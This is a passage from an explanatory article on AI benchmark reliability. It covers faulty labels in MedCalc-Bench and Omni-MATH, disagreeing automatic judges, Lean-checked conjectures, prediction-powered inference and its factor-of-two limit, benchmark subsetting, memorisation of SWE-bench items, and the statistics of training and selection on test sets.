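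On all 887 items, the copy trained on recomputed labels led by 8.7 points, 71.4% to 62.6%. Most of the labels used for grading were also recomputed, which favours the copy trained on labels from the same process. The advantage was only about one point on three related tests: a general medical exam and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. Some of the gain may also have come from learning when to say that a score can't be computed, because the original labels always gave an answer. The experiment used only one small model, so larger models may respond differently.

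### Omni-MATH-2 and its automatic judges

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems collected from contest pages and a mathematics forum. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, describe a corrected version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6%) and marked 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading, which left 4,181 problems in the cleaned set.

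Of the 247 marked problems, 115 ask for a proof, 61 originally came with an image and 54 ask for an estimate. One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure is missing. GPT-5's output was a request for the missing figure, and the automatic judge graded it as wrong because it did not match the reference answer, 23. In another problem, GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 was about 10% above the true value and would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's scoring rule, but the judge gave it no credit.

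Another marked problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem at a 2023 contest. No one could work this out without seeing the contest papers, yet GPT-5 correctly answered 22. It had probably seen the papers, or this problem's answer, in training.

The cleaned set still needs a judge that can recognise when two mathematical expressions are equal. The makers of Omni-MATH had trained a model called Omni-Judge for this purpose. Ballon and colleagues graded the same responses with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, and obtained different scores and a different ranking:

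| Model | Graded by GPT-5 mini | Graded by Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

With more than 4,000 items, sampling error is only about ±1 point, but changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.5 points and dropped it from first place to third. More items would therefore not have settled which model was better. The difference between judges was greater on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge gave Gemini a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and gave Kimi a score 3.9 points higher.

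Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers, to determine which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases that remained after faulty problems were excluded. In one case, it did not treat 1/2 + √93/6 and (3 + √93)/6 as equal. This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge, but only for answers on which the judges disagreed.

The mathematicians also found 14 faulty problems among the 100 disagreements, including 11 with wrong or incomplete reference answers. The earlier cleaning had missed them because it covered only the questions. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including $m=9$ and $n=2$, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution. GPT-5 mini rejected it because it had been told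 to treat the reference as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted it for bad reasons.

### What each kind of set can measure

The effect of size and faults can be compared directly for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. The table assumes that the faults are random and always reject a correct answer, that the items divide evenly into 50 topics, and that two models being compared disagree on 14% of sound items:

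| | 10,000 items, 2% faulty | 10,000 items, 20% faulty | 500 items, none faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 88.2% | 72% | 90% |
| 95% interval, whole set | ±0.6 points | ±0.9 points | ±2.6 points |
| Items per topic | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| 95% interval, one topic | ±4.5 points | ±6.2 points | about ±19 points |
| Smallest gap between two models that the set reliably detects | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | 4.7 points |
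| Share of recorded failures caused by the item | 17% | 71% | 0% |

The large sets are much better for comparing a model's performance across topics. With 200 items per topic, a developer can see that a model does noticeably worse in one topic than in another, whereas ten items per topic can reveal only an extreme weakness. A 20% fault rate lowers the scores of all topics by about the same proportion, so the comparison remains useful. But one broken script could wrongly make a topic look like the model's weakest.

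Large sets are also better at separating models with similar scores, provided the faults affect both models alike. That condition failed in the Omni-Judge case, where Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 5.4 points under one judge and was level with it under the other. The shift was about five times the smallest gap that 10,000 items can detect. Anyone using a large set to rank models should regrade a sample with a different grader before trusting a lead of one or two points.

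Large test sets are better for finding rare failures, but using them this way takes considerable work. If a model fails on one sound item in 1,000, a set of 10,000 items should contain about ten such failures, while a set of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing any. But if 2% of the large set is faulty, those ten failures are mixed in with about 200 false ones. Someone has to read all 210, perhaps with help from an automatic audit, though this is still far less work than verifying 10,000 items in advance.

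A verified set is better for learning from a single failure and for measuring absolute scores. If 20% of items are faulty, most of the recorded failures of a model that is 90% accurate come from errors in the items. The original MedCalc-Bench would badly mislead a hospital that wants to know how often a model calculates a risk score correctly, though its ranking of models might still be roughly right.

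In practice, verified sets are rarely free of faults, as the audits of FrontierMath and HLE showed. A 500-item set with 16% faulty items has most of the weaknesses of a carelessly built automatic set and few of its advantages.

### Do the items represent the ability?

Even a large set with perfect answers can measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a benchmark's score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. If a test of "mathematical reasoning" contains only school arithmetic, a high score is good evidence of skill at arithmetic but weak evidence of mathematical reasoning in general.

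Bean and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in almost all the benchmarks they reviewed. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The choice of items is a large part of the problem. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on *convenience sampling*, which means using whatever material was easy to get. Only 17% used random sampling from a defined range of tasks. For example, contestants in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers, however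 many past papers the builder collects.

Automatic generation can make this worse by adding many items of the same kind. Nearly half of the reviewed benchmarks included synthetic examples. MedCalc-Bench could easily have ten times as many patient descriptions. That would give a better estimate of performance on its 55 calculators but no information about any others. Its descriptions also come from journals, which tend to publish unusual cases, so they may not resemble an ordinary hospital's records.

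Verification doesn't solve this problem either. HLE's difficulty filter, for example, makes the exam unrepresentative of academic questions in general, however carefully experts check the answers. A grader can also narrow a test by checking only part of the task. In one task Xiao and Cai examined, an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader checks only the cost, so an agent that gives the right total but says wrongly whether the budget covers it gets full credit.

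Bean and colleagues recommend random or *stratified* sampling, in which the builder divides the subject into parts and draws items from each. They argue that a small set designed this way can have better construct validity than a larger one. They reviewed how benchmarks were made and did not test this claim by experiment. The review's judgements are also somewhat subjective, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa-type coefficient of 0.52). Still, the argument is sound, because collecting more items from an unrepresentative source only measures that source more precisely.

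### When a machine can check the answer

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check answers with near certainty, so a large test set can be graded without the usual loss of reliability. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow fixed logical rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. The kernel needs no reference answer and works equally well on proofs that no human has read.

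Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean for FrontierMath Erdős because its 68 conjectures were unsolved, so no expert could have supplied the answers. A model must submit a Lean proof or disproof of each conjecture. A checker called Comparator compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It rejects proofs that address a slightly different conjecture, redefine a term to make the problem trivial, or assume what they should prove. It then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

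Checking solutions with Lean is more reliable than writing a separate checking program for each problem. Epoch AI's other collection of open problems uses separate programs, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. With Lean, all the items depend on the same few pieces of software, which many people use and test. That software could still contain bugs, but Epoch AI expects false positives to be very rare (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

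The weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean, because Lean can check that a proof matches the formal statement but not that the statement matches the intended problem. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a collection of mathematics exercises. It found that 28% were mathematically false and another 27% were not false but did not match the original exercise. In six other benchmarks, the share of statements that did not match ranged from 4.8% to 60%. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a widely used set.

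Such faults can raise or lower scores, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* showed by retesting on corrected problems. Omitting a necessary condition may make a true theorem false, and so unprovable, while adding an extra condition may make a hard theorem easy. In FrontierMath Erdős, where models may also submit disproofs, a careless translation could make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivially false, and a model would get credit for a disproof that didn't resolve the original conjecture.

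Fifty of the 68 statements came from a collection maintained by Google DeepMind, and an AI system translated the other 18. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it warned that the 18 might contain errors and said it was looking for more expert reviewers. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Bloom checked each of these statements against the original problem. He also wrote an informal explanation of each of the five solutions that GPT-6 Astra found in the official run and in later attempts with larger budgets. He would probably have noticed if a solution had exploited a bad translation.

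*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements and reports 291 corrected mistranslations so far. People with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Most of the errors arose in translation, but some revealed gaps in the original. One Erdős problem was to determine whether a certain pattern occurs infinitely often, but its wording didn't exclude cases in which the pattern obviously can't. Mathematicians may have taken those exclusions for granted, but Lean requires every condition to be written out.

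AI systems help find these errors by regularly trying to prove and disprove the statements. When a system unexpectedly succeeds on an open problem, the cause is usually a bad translation. *Formal Conjectures* also includes 2,144 small tests, such as easy cases with known answers, to catch mistakes in the definitions.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes another check, for problems with exactly one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. This check flagged 1.8% of the problems whose formal statements GPT-5.6 Sol had written. The true error rate is probably higher, because many wrong statements still allow only one answer.

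Experts can usually check a formal statement much faster than a solution, since many statements are only a few lines long and a proof can be enormous. The same amount of expert time therefore covers more problems when a machine checks the proofs. But the method works only for problems that someone can state exactly in Lean, which excludes most medical, legal and scientific questions, and even some areas of mathematics for which Lean's library lacks the definitions.

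Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. An accepted proof is almost certainly correct, but a model that fails may have found the right idea and run out of budget while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's proof resolving the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. A score on FrontierMath Erdős therefore measures both mathematical ability and skill with Lean, and could be much lower than a score for the mathematics alone.

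Machine checking also doesn't make the items representative. Bloom's selection reflects his own favourite topics as well as Erdős's. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and a single new idea might conceivably solve all seven.

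## Correcting a large automatic test set with a small verified one

Most subjects have nothing like Lean, and a builder with a large automatic set in medicine or law can't tell from the scores how much the set's faults distort them. Experts can estimate this by grading a random sample instead of the whole set. The average difference between their grades and the automatic ones estimates how far off the large set's score is. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data such as predicted protein structures, building on older survey-sampling techniques. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to evaluating AI models in *AutoEval Done Right* (2025).

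### From automatic grades to a corrected score

An *automatic grade* here is 1 if the model's answer matches an unverified reference answer, or if an AI judge accepts it, and 0 otherwise. An *expert grade* is 1 if the answer is correct according to experts who have checked the item. The method has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ items at random from the large set and have experts grade the model's answers to them.
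2. Grade the model automatically on those $n$ items and on the $N$ others.
3. On each of the $n$ items, subtract the automatic grade from the expert grade, and average the differences.
4. Add this average to the average automatic grade on the $N$ other items.

If $s$ is an expert grade and $\tilde{s}$ an automatic one, the corrected score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\tilde{s}_i).$$

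On average, the first term equals the mean automatic grade, and the second equals the mean expert grade minus the mean automatic grade. The mean automatic grade cancels, so the sum on average equals the mean expert grade, however bad the automatic grader is. For right-or-wrong grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this holds exactly at any sample size.

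A bad grader does make the result less precise. The variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde{s})}{n}.$$

A large pool of automatic grades makes the first term tiny. The second term depends on how often the automatic and expert grades differ, and only more expert grades or a better automatic grader can reduce it.

### An example with 200 expert grades

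Suppose an automatic set has 10,200 items. Experts grade a model's answers to 200 of them, drawn at random, with these results:

| | Automatic grade: correct | Automatic grade: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade: correct | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Expert grade: wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The automatic grader wrongly rejected 18 answers and wrongly accepted 4, so the experts' average is 14/200, or 7 points, higher. If the model's automatic score on the other 10,000 items is 72%, its corrected score is 79%. The builder could report any of four results:

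| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grades only | 72% | ±0.9 points |
| Expert grades only | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Both, by the formula above | 79% | ±4.6 points |
| Both, with the best weight | 79.4% | ±3.9 points |

The automatic score has by far the narrowest interval, but it is probably about 7 points too low.

The weight in the last row comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, who wanted to prevent a poor grader from making the result worse. Suppose the grader tossed a coin for each answer. The corrected score of a model that is right 80% of the time would still be 80% on average, but its interval would be ±8.9 points, wider than with the expert grades alone. They therefore multiply the automatic part by a weight $\lambda$:

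$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{s}_i\right).$$

In this form, the term in brackets compares the model's automatic scores on the pool and on the experts' sample, which indicates whether the experts happened to get easy items. In the example the model scored 72% on the pool and 73% on the sample, so the sample was probably a little too easy, and the correction lowers the experts' 80% slightly. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the automatic grades. The best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde{s})$ divided by $(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})$, which is about 0.63 here and close to 0 for the coin.

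### How many expert grades the method saves

With the best weight and a very large pool, the corrected score is as precise as if experts had graded $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many items, where $\rho$ is the correlation between expert and automatic grades. For 200 expert grades and a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation | The 200 expert grades are worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
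| 0 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | ±4.0 points |
| 0.9 | about 1,050 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.95 | about 2,050 | ±1.7 points |

The correlation in the example is 0.71, so the automatic grades roughly double the effective number of expert grades. With 10,000 automatic grades, the 200 expert grades are as informative as 395 expert grades alone. Adding more automatic grades would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise this to only 403.

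The rate at which a judge agrees with experts, which builders often report, is a poor guide to how much expert work the judge saves. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers and its average grade is exactly right, but its grades have zero correlation with the experts' grades, so it saves no expert work.

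For an automatic set whose faulty items reject correct answers, the saving has a simple form. If the model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the items is faulty, each expert grade is worth

$$a + \frac{1-a}{e}$$

expert grades. Take a model that is 90% accurate. With 2% faulty items, 200 expert grades are worth 1,180, but with 20% faulty items they are worth only 280. The saving also shrinks as models improve. For a model that is 98% accurate, 200 expert grades are worth fewer than 400 even if only 2% of the items are faulty.

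### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this is a general problem. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert grades without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge grades.

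The proof assumes that each answer is graded right or wrong and that experts grade a uniformly random sample. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. The correction must use only the grades, and not, for example, the wording of the questions. It must also estimate the judge's bias separately for each model, because a judge can be harsh on one model and lenient on another.

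The best case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model is right on 980 of 1,000 answers, and the judge also agrees with the experts on 980. At best, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. The 960 accepted answers are then all correct, so an expert learns nothing by grading them, but each of the 40 rejected answers is as likely to be right as wrong. The variance per item falls from 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, without the judge to 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, with it. Since about half the variance remains, each expert grade is worth about two grades without the judge.

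In most cases the saving is smaller. The proof implies that it is at most twice the model's score, or 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time. If the questions have two possible answers and the model is right on every question the judge gets right, and on some others, each expert grade is worth at most 1.125.

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations on real benchmarks. For MMLU, they replaced the reference answers with a leading model's answers and graded other models against them. The saving was often far below a factor of two, and it exceeded two only when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 each chose the better of two chatbot responses, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no grade increased the saving somewhat, but not beyond a factor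 of two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem depends on whether the judge is better than the model under test, not on how good the models are in absolute terms. When a laboratory releases its strongest model, a better judge may not exist.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can reduce the number of expert grades needed even further. If its error rate is at least $\varepsilon$ times the model's, the limit is a factor of $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a quarter of the model's error rate could reduce the number by a factor of up to eight. In the example with 200 expert grades, the automatic grader made 22 mistakes and the model 40, which puts the limit at 3.6. Grading can be much easier than answering. Lean can check a proof that no available model could have found, and a judge that has a correct reference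 answer only needs to recognise a match.

A builder could also try to get round the limit by sending experts more of the rejected answers than of the accepted ones and weighting the results to compensate. In the case with 40 rejected answers, this would be extremely efficient if the builder knew in advance that all the accepted answers were correct, because only those 40 would be in doubt. But the builder doesn't know that, and even if experts check 100 accepted answers and find no mistakes, up to 3.7% of the accepted answers could still be wrong, which is almost twice the model's true error rate. Dorner and colleagues also applied the correction separately to each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the saving stayed below a factor of two in every subject.

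Other researchers have relaxed different conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect graders and no expert grades, but it must assume that the graders err independently once the method accounts for features such as an item's difficulty. This assumption is risky for a benchmark because AI models often share mistakes. Both approaches are consistent with the limit, because each adds an assumption or information that the theorem leaves out.

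Reported savings are mostly modest too. In the studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* reports a 42% lower labelling cost for one company's model at equal precision. That is about 1.7 times the precision for the same money, although crowd workers, unlike an AI judge, are a substantial part of the cost.

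### What the expert sample has to be like

The sample must be random. If experts in the example had graded only the 54 answers that the automatic grader rejected, they would have found 18 of them correct, an average difference of 33 points. Adding that to 72% gives an impossible score of 105%. Audits that start from models' failures help find faults, but builders can't use them for this correction unless they also sample the other items.

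The sample must also come from the set being corrected. Guo used AI judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images from several sources. When he corrected the judges' counts with error rates measured on other image sets, the estimate for the whole collection ranged from 37% to 58%. When he used error rates measured against human labels from ImageNet-Hard itself, the estimate was 40%, close to the 36% that the human labels gave directly.

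The method treats expert grades as the truth, and the interval won't reveal any errors in them, so they have to be better than the automatic ones. FrontierMath and HLE show that one expert review may not be enough. Independent solutions and adjudication are feasible for the 200 items in the sample, though not for all 10,200.

The builder should also leave the automatic grader unchanged once the experts have started. If someone rewrites the grader's instructions until it agrees with the 200 expert grades, its errors will look smaller on the sample than on the pool, and the correction will be too small.

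Very small samples are unreliable. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report judge-based statistics from fewer than 15 expert labels, because the correction can then do worse than the expert labels alone. The usual confidence interval also fails near 0% and 100%, as it does for ordinary scores.

Each score a builder reports needs at least 15 expert grades, so reporting results by category takes many more. If the 10,200 items cover 50 topics, a random 200 includes about four per topic, and 15 per topic would take 750. An overall correction can't replace these grades. In the earlier example of a broken script that rejects every answer in one topic, the correction would raise the overall score by about 2 points, but adding 2 points to every topic would leave the broken one near zero. Guo found that a judge's reliability can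 vary this much in practice, with his two judges together catching about two-thirds of the wrong labels in some parts of ImageNet-Hard but almost none in ImageNet-A.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) studies estimates for categories with few expert labels. It also warns against choosing between these estimates by testing them against the same expert labels used to produce them, because this makes the methods that rely most on those labels look more accurate than they are.

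To compare two models, the builder should have experts grade both on the same sample, then correct the gap between the models' scores. Without this correction, an automatic judge can exactly reverse the order of a group of models. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens on two-answer questions when every model in the group gets right every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks each model wrong on exactly those extra questions, so the best model loses the most points.

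Once experts have verified the reference answers to 200 short-answer questions, a builder can use those answers to correct any number of models' scores, but for essays or code, experts must grade each new model's outputs.

### Choosing a small subset to save computation

Running a model on a large benchmark can be expensive even when nobody has to check the answers. One full run of HELM, a collection of language-model tests, took over 4,000 hours of processor time, or more than $10,000 in fees. Several methods therefore predict the full score from a small part of the benchmark. They superficially resemble prediction-powered inference, but they don't correct errors in the existing reference answers.

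In the best-known example, *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 395 models and used item response theory to group questions that the same models tended to get right. They then took one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, they predicted the full scores of newer models to within 2 points on average. A plain random sample would need about 400 questions to be as accurate for a model that scores 60%.

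Careful selection may matter less than this suggests. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per new model. A random sample did very well when a regression fitted on earlier models' results was used to predict the full score from it. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the sample, while the best method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced it by 30%. *MINCE* (2026) also found random subsets about as good as stratified or clustered ones. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which chose 32 of 295 computer-use tasks, a selection inspired by item response theory missed the full score by 8.1 points on average and a random one by 6.0, though another selection method reduced the error to 4.4.

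These predictions are least reliable for new models that are more accurate than all the earlier ones, which are the models developers most want to test. For such models, most of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried did no better than a random sample's average. The exception, which used the same arithmetic as prediction-powered inference, predicted the new model's result on each item from earlier models' results, then corrected the predictions by their average error on the 50 items the new model had answered. Its gains were modest and shrank as the accuracy gap between the new and earlier models grew.

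Researchers can also select questions by their content instead of by past results. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chose questions by the mental skills they require and used 2% of HLE, about 50 questions, to predict full HLE scores with an average error of 2.9 points. But roughly a quarter of HLE's text-only questions needed a change to the question or answer, and those faults affect the published scores that the method predicts.

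Having experts verify only the selected items doesn't solve this. In *tinyBenchmarks*, a question represents its group because models' results on it, under the old reference answers, resembled their results on the rest of the group. If experts correct its answer, the resemblance may disappear, and the correction doesn't show how many other questions in the group are faulty. To save both computation and expert time, a builder can run the model on a random subset of the questions and have experts grade a random part of that subset.

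## Why verified test sets are seldom used for training

Developers rarely train on verified test sets, mainly because an item stops working as a test once a model has learned its answer, and replacing it can take hours of expert work. Most verified sets are also too small to teach a broad skill, and many are so hard that current training methods get little out of them. Developers instead use larger collections with less reliable answers, even though correct answers are as useful for training as for testing. When Ye and colleagues recomputed the labels in MedCalc-Bench's training set, training on the same items improved a small model more than twice as much.

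### What happens when a model has seen the test

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's items and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. Memorisation helps only on items that the model couldn't have solved anyway, so it adds 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 points, and the model scores 68%. In general, a model with true accuracy $a$ that has memorised a share $m$ of the answers scores

$$a + m(1-a).$$

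The number of items doesn't appear in this formula, so memorisation inflates the score on a large test as much as on a small one. If a developer trains on the whole test until the model has memorised every answer, $m$ is 1 and even a very weak model scores 100%.

Models can also learn answers without anyone intending it. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public, and many model developers use their code and release notes as training data. One item, from the Python web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this item included the fact that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1, so the model had learned about the required parameter from outside the item.

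To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every item in the set. GPT-5 received the item's identifier, bug report, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

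All three models had memorised parts of the benchmark. Given a fragment of one bug report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair, which makes Django skip a database query when the username or password is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the file and function that another repair had changed, and reproduced a developer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a report and its repair, including the line numbers, from the item's identifier alone.

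OpenAI published examples instead of counts, so its findings don't show how many points memorisation added to any model's score. A model that recalls a repair under persistent questioning may not use it during a test, though the `edit_only` case shows that models sometimes do. Using the same questioning, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it now recommends, and no model reproduced a complete repair from it.

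Researchers occasionally train on test items deliberately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to check solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. To reduce overfitting, they widened the range of training problems by moving 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training data, which left 500 for testing. At their best score of 78.2%, the sampling error is ±3.6 points on 500 problems, compared with ±1.1 on the full 5,000. They released the training data, so anyone who uses all of it also has to avoid testing on those 4,500 problems.

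### Too few items, and too hard

A few hundred items can't cover much of a subject. HLE has 2,500 public questions, an average of fewer than 25 per subject, and a large model can easily memorise 25 answers without getting better at the subject. By comparison, Lightman and colleagues' training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, all for one skill, checking school and competition mathematics.

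Difficulty is a problem because reinforcement learning works by making successful attempts more likely, and a model rarely succeeds on a hard item. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and write it as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ measures how strongly the model favours successful attempts. Training works by raising $z$, and the effect of a small increase on the success rate is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

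This is also the variance of a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is largest when the model succeeds half the time and approaches zero when the model nearly always fails or succeeds.

Many training methods compare a group of attempts at the same item and reward those that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the item. With eight attempts per group, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure depends strongly on $p$:

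| Success rate $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Groups of eight with both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 7.7% |

HLE accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath when Epoch AI announced it. At a success rate of 1%, a developer would need to run about 13 groups of eight attempts, or 104 attempts in total, to get one group the model can learn from.

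Faulty items make this worse. When an item's reference answer is wrong, only attempts that make the same mistake earn a reward. Suppose 80 of 100 hard items are sound and 20 are faulty, and the model solves the sound ones 1% of the time but gives the wrong reference answer on the faulty ones 5% of the time. Attempting all 100 items once then earns an average of 0.8 rewards for correct answers and 1.0 for wrong ones, so training would reinforce mistakes more often than correct answers.

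Partial credit can help when a model fails nearly every attempt. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) studies models that write a program together with a proof that it works. Almost all attempts fail at first, and a pass-or-fail reward treats a proof that is one step short the same as a program that doesn't compile. The paper therefore bases the reward on the checker's detailed error messages. Most exam questions don't provide this information, because their grader checks only the final answer.

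Later models can solve items that were once too hard. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier puts those problems near the other end of the table, where training on them would again be nearly useless. The problems would have been good training material in between, when models solved about half of them. But that is also when a test is best at telling models apart, and a developer who trained on the problems then could no longer have used them as a test.

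### Overfitting by choosing the best version

Scores can become misleading even if no model trains on the test. A developer may produce many versions of a model, test them all and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose there are 100 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and their results on a 200-item test are independent. The standard error of each score is 2.8 points. The highest of 100 values drawn from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the selected version would score about 87% on this test but average 80% on new items.

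The size of this illusion depends on the number of items and, more weakly, on the number of versions:

| Items | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +4.3 points | +6.8 | +8.7 |
| 500 | +2.7 points | +4.4 | +5.6 |
| 5,000 | +0.9 points | +1.4 | +1.8 |

The ordinary confidence interval does not correct for picking a score because it was high. For a score of 87% on 200 items, it therefore runs from about 82% to 92%, which excludes the true value.

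Real versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance than those of independent versions would. If any two versions disagree on 14% of items, instead of the 32% expected from independent ones, the best of 100 scores about 4.7 points too high on a 200-item test. If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real, but you can't tell how much from the score alone.

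The same thing happens more slowly when developers read a model's failures on a test, adjust its instructions, and test again. They can avoid the problem by choosing between versions on one set of items and testing the chosen version on a separate set. This is hard with a small verified set, because both parts need enough items to give reliable results.

### Checking mathematics step by step

Training needs far more items than experts can verify, so developers usually combine a small verified test set with a large training set whose labels cost less to produce. They do this, for example, when training *process reward models*, which score every step of a written solution instead of only its final answer. Developers use these models to choose the best of several solutions or to reward good reasoning during training.

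Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the test, ProcessBench, from 3,400 solutions that AI models had written to mathematics problems. The model under test has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

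They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the experts made at least 17,000 judgements, or about five for each item kept. The annotators could see the original reference solutions, because even doctoral students hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The first three experts agreed on less than half of the wrong solutions to the hardest problems.

These labels identify errors that an automatic grader would miss if it checked only final answers. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH.

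Lightman and colleagues built the training set PRM800K by paying people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly chose wrong solutions that their current model rated highly, because the model learns more from a label when it is mistaken. In a smaller experiment, where a large model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

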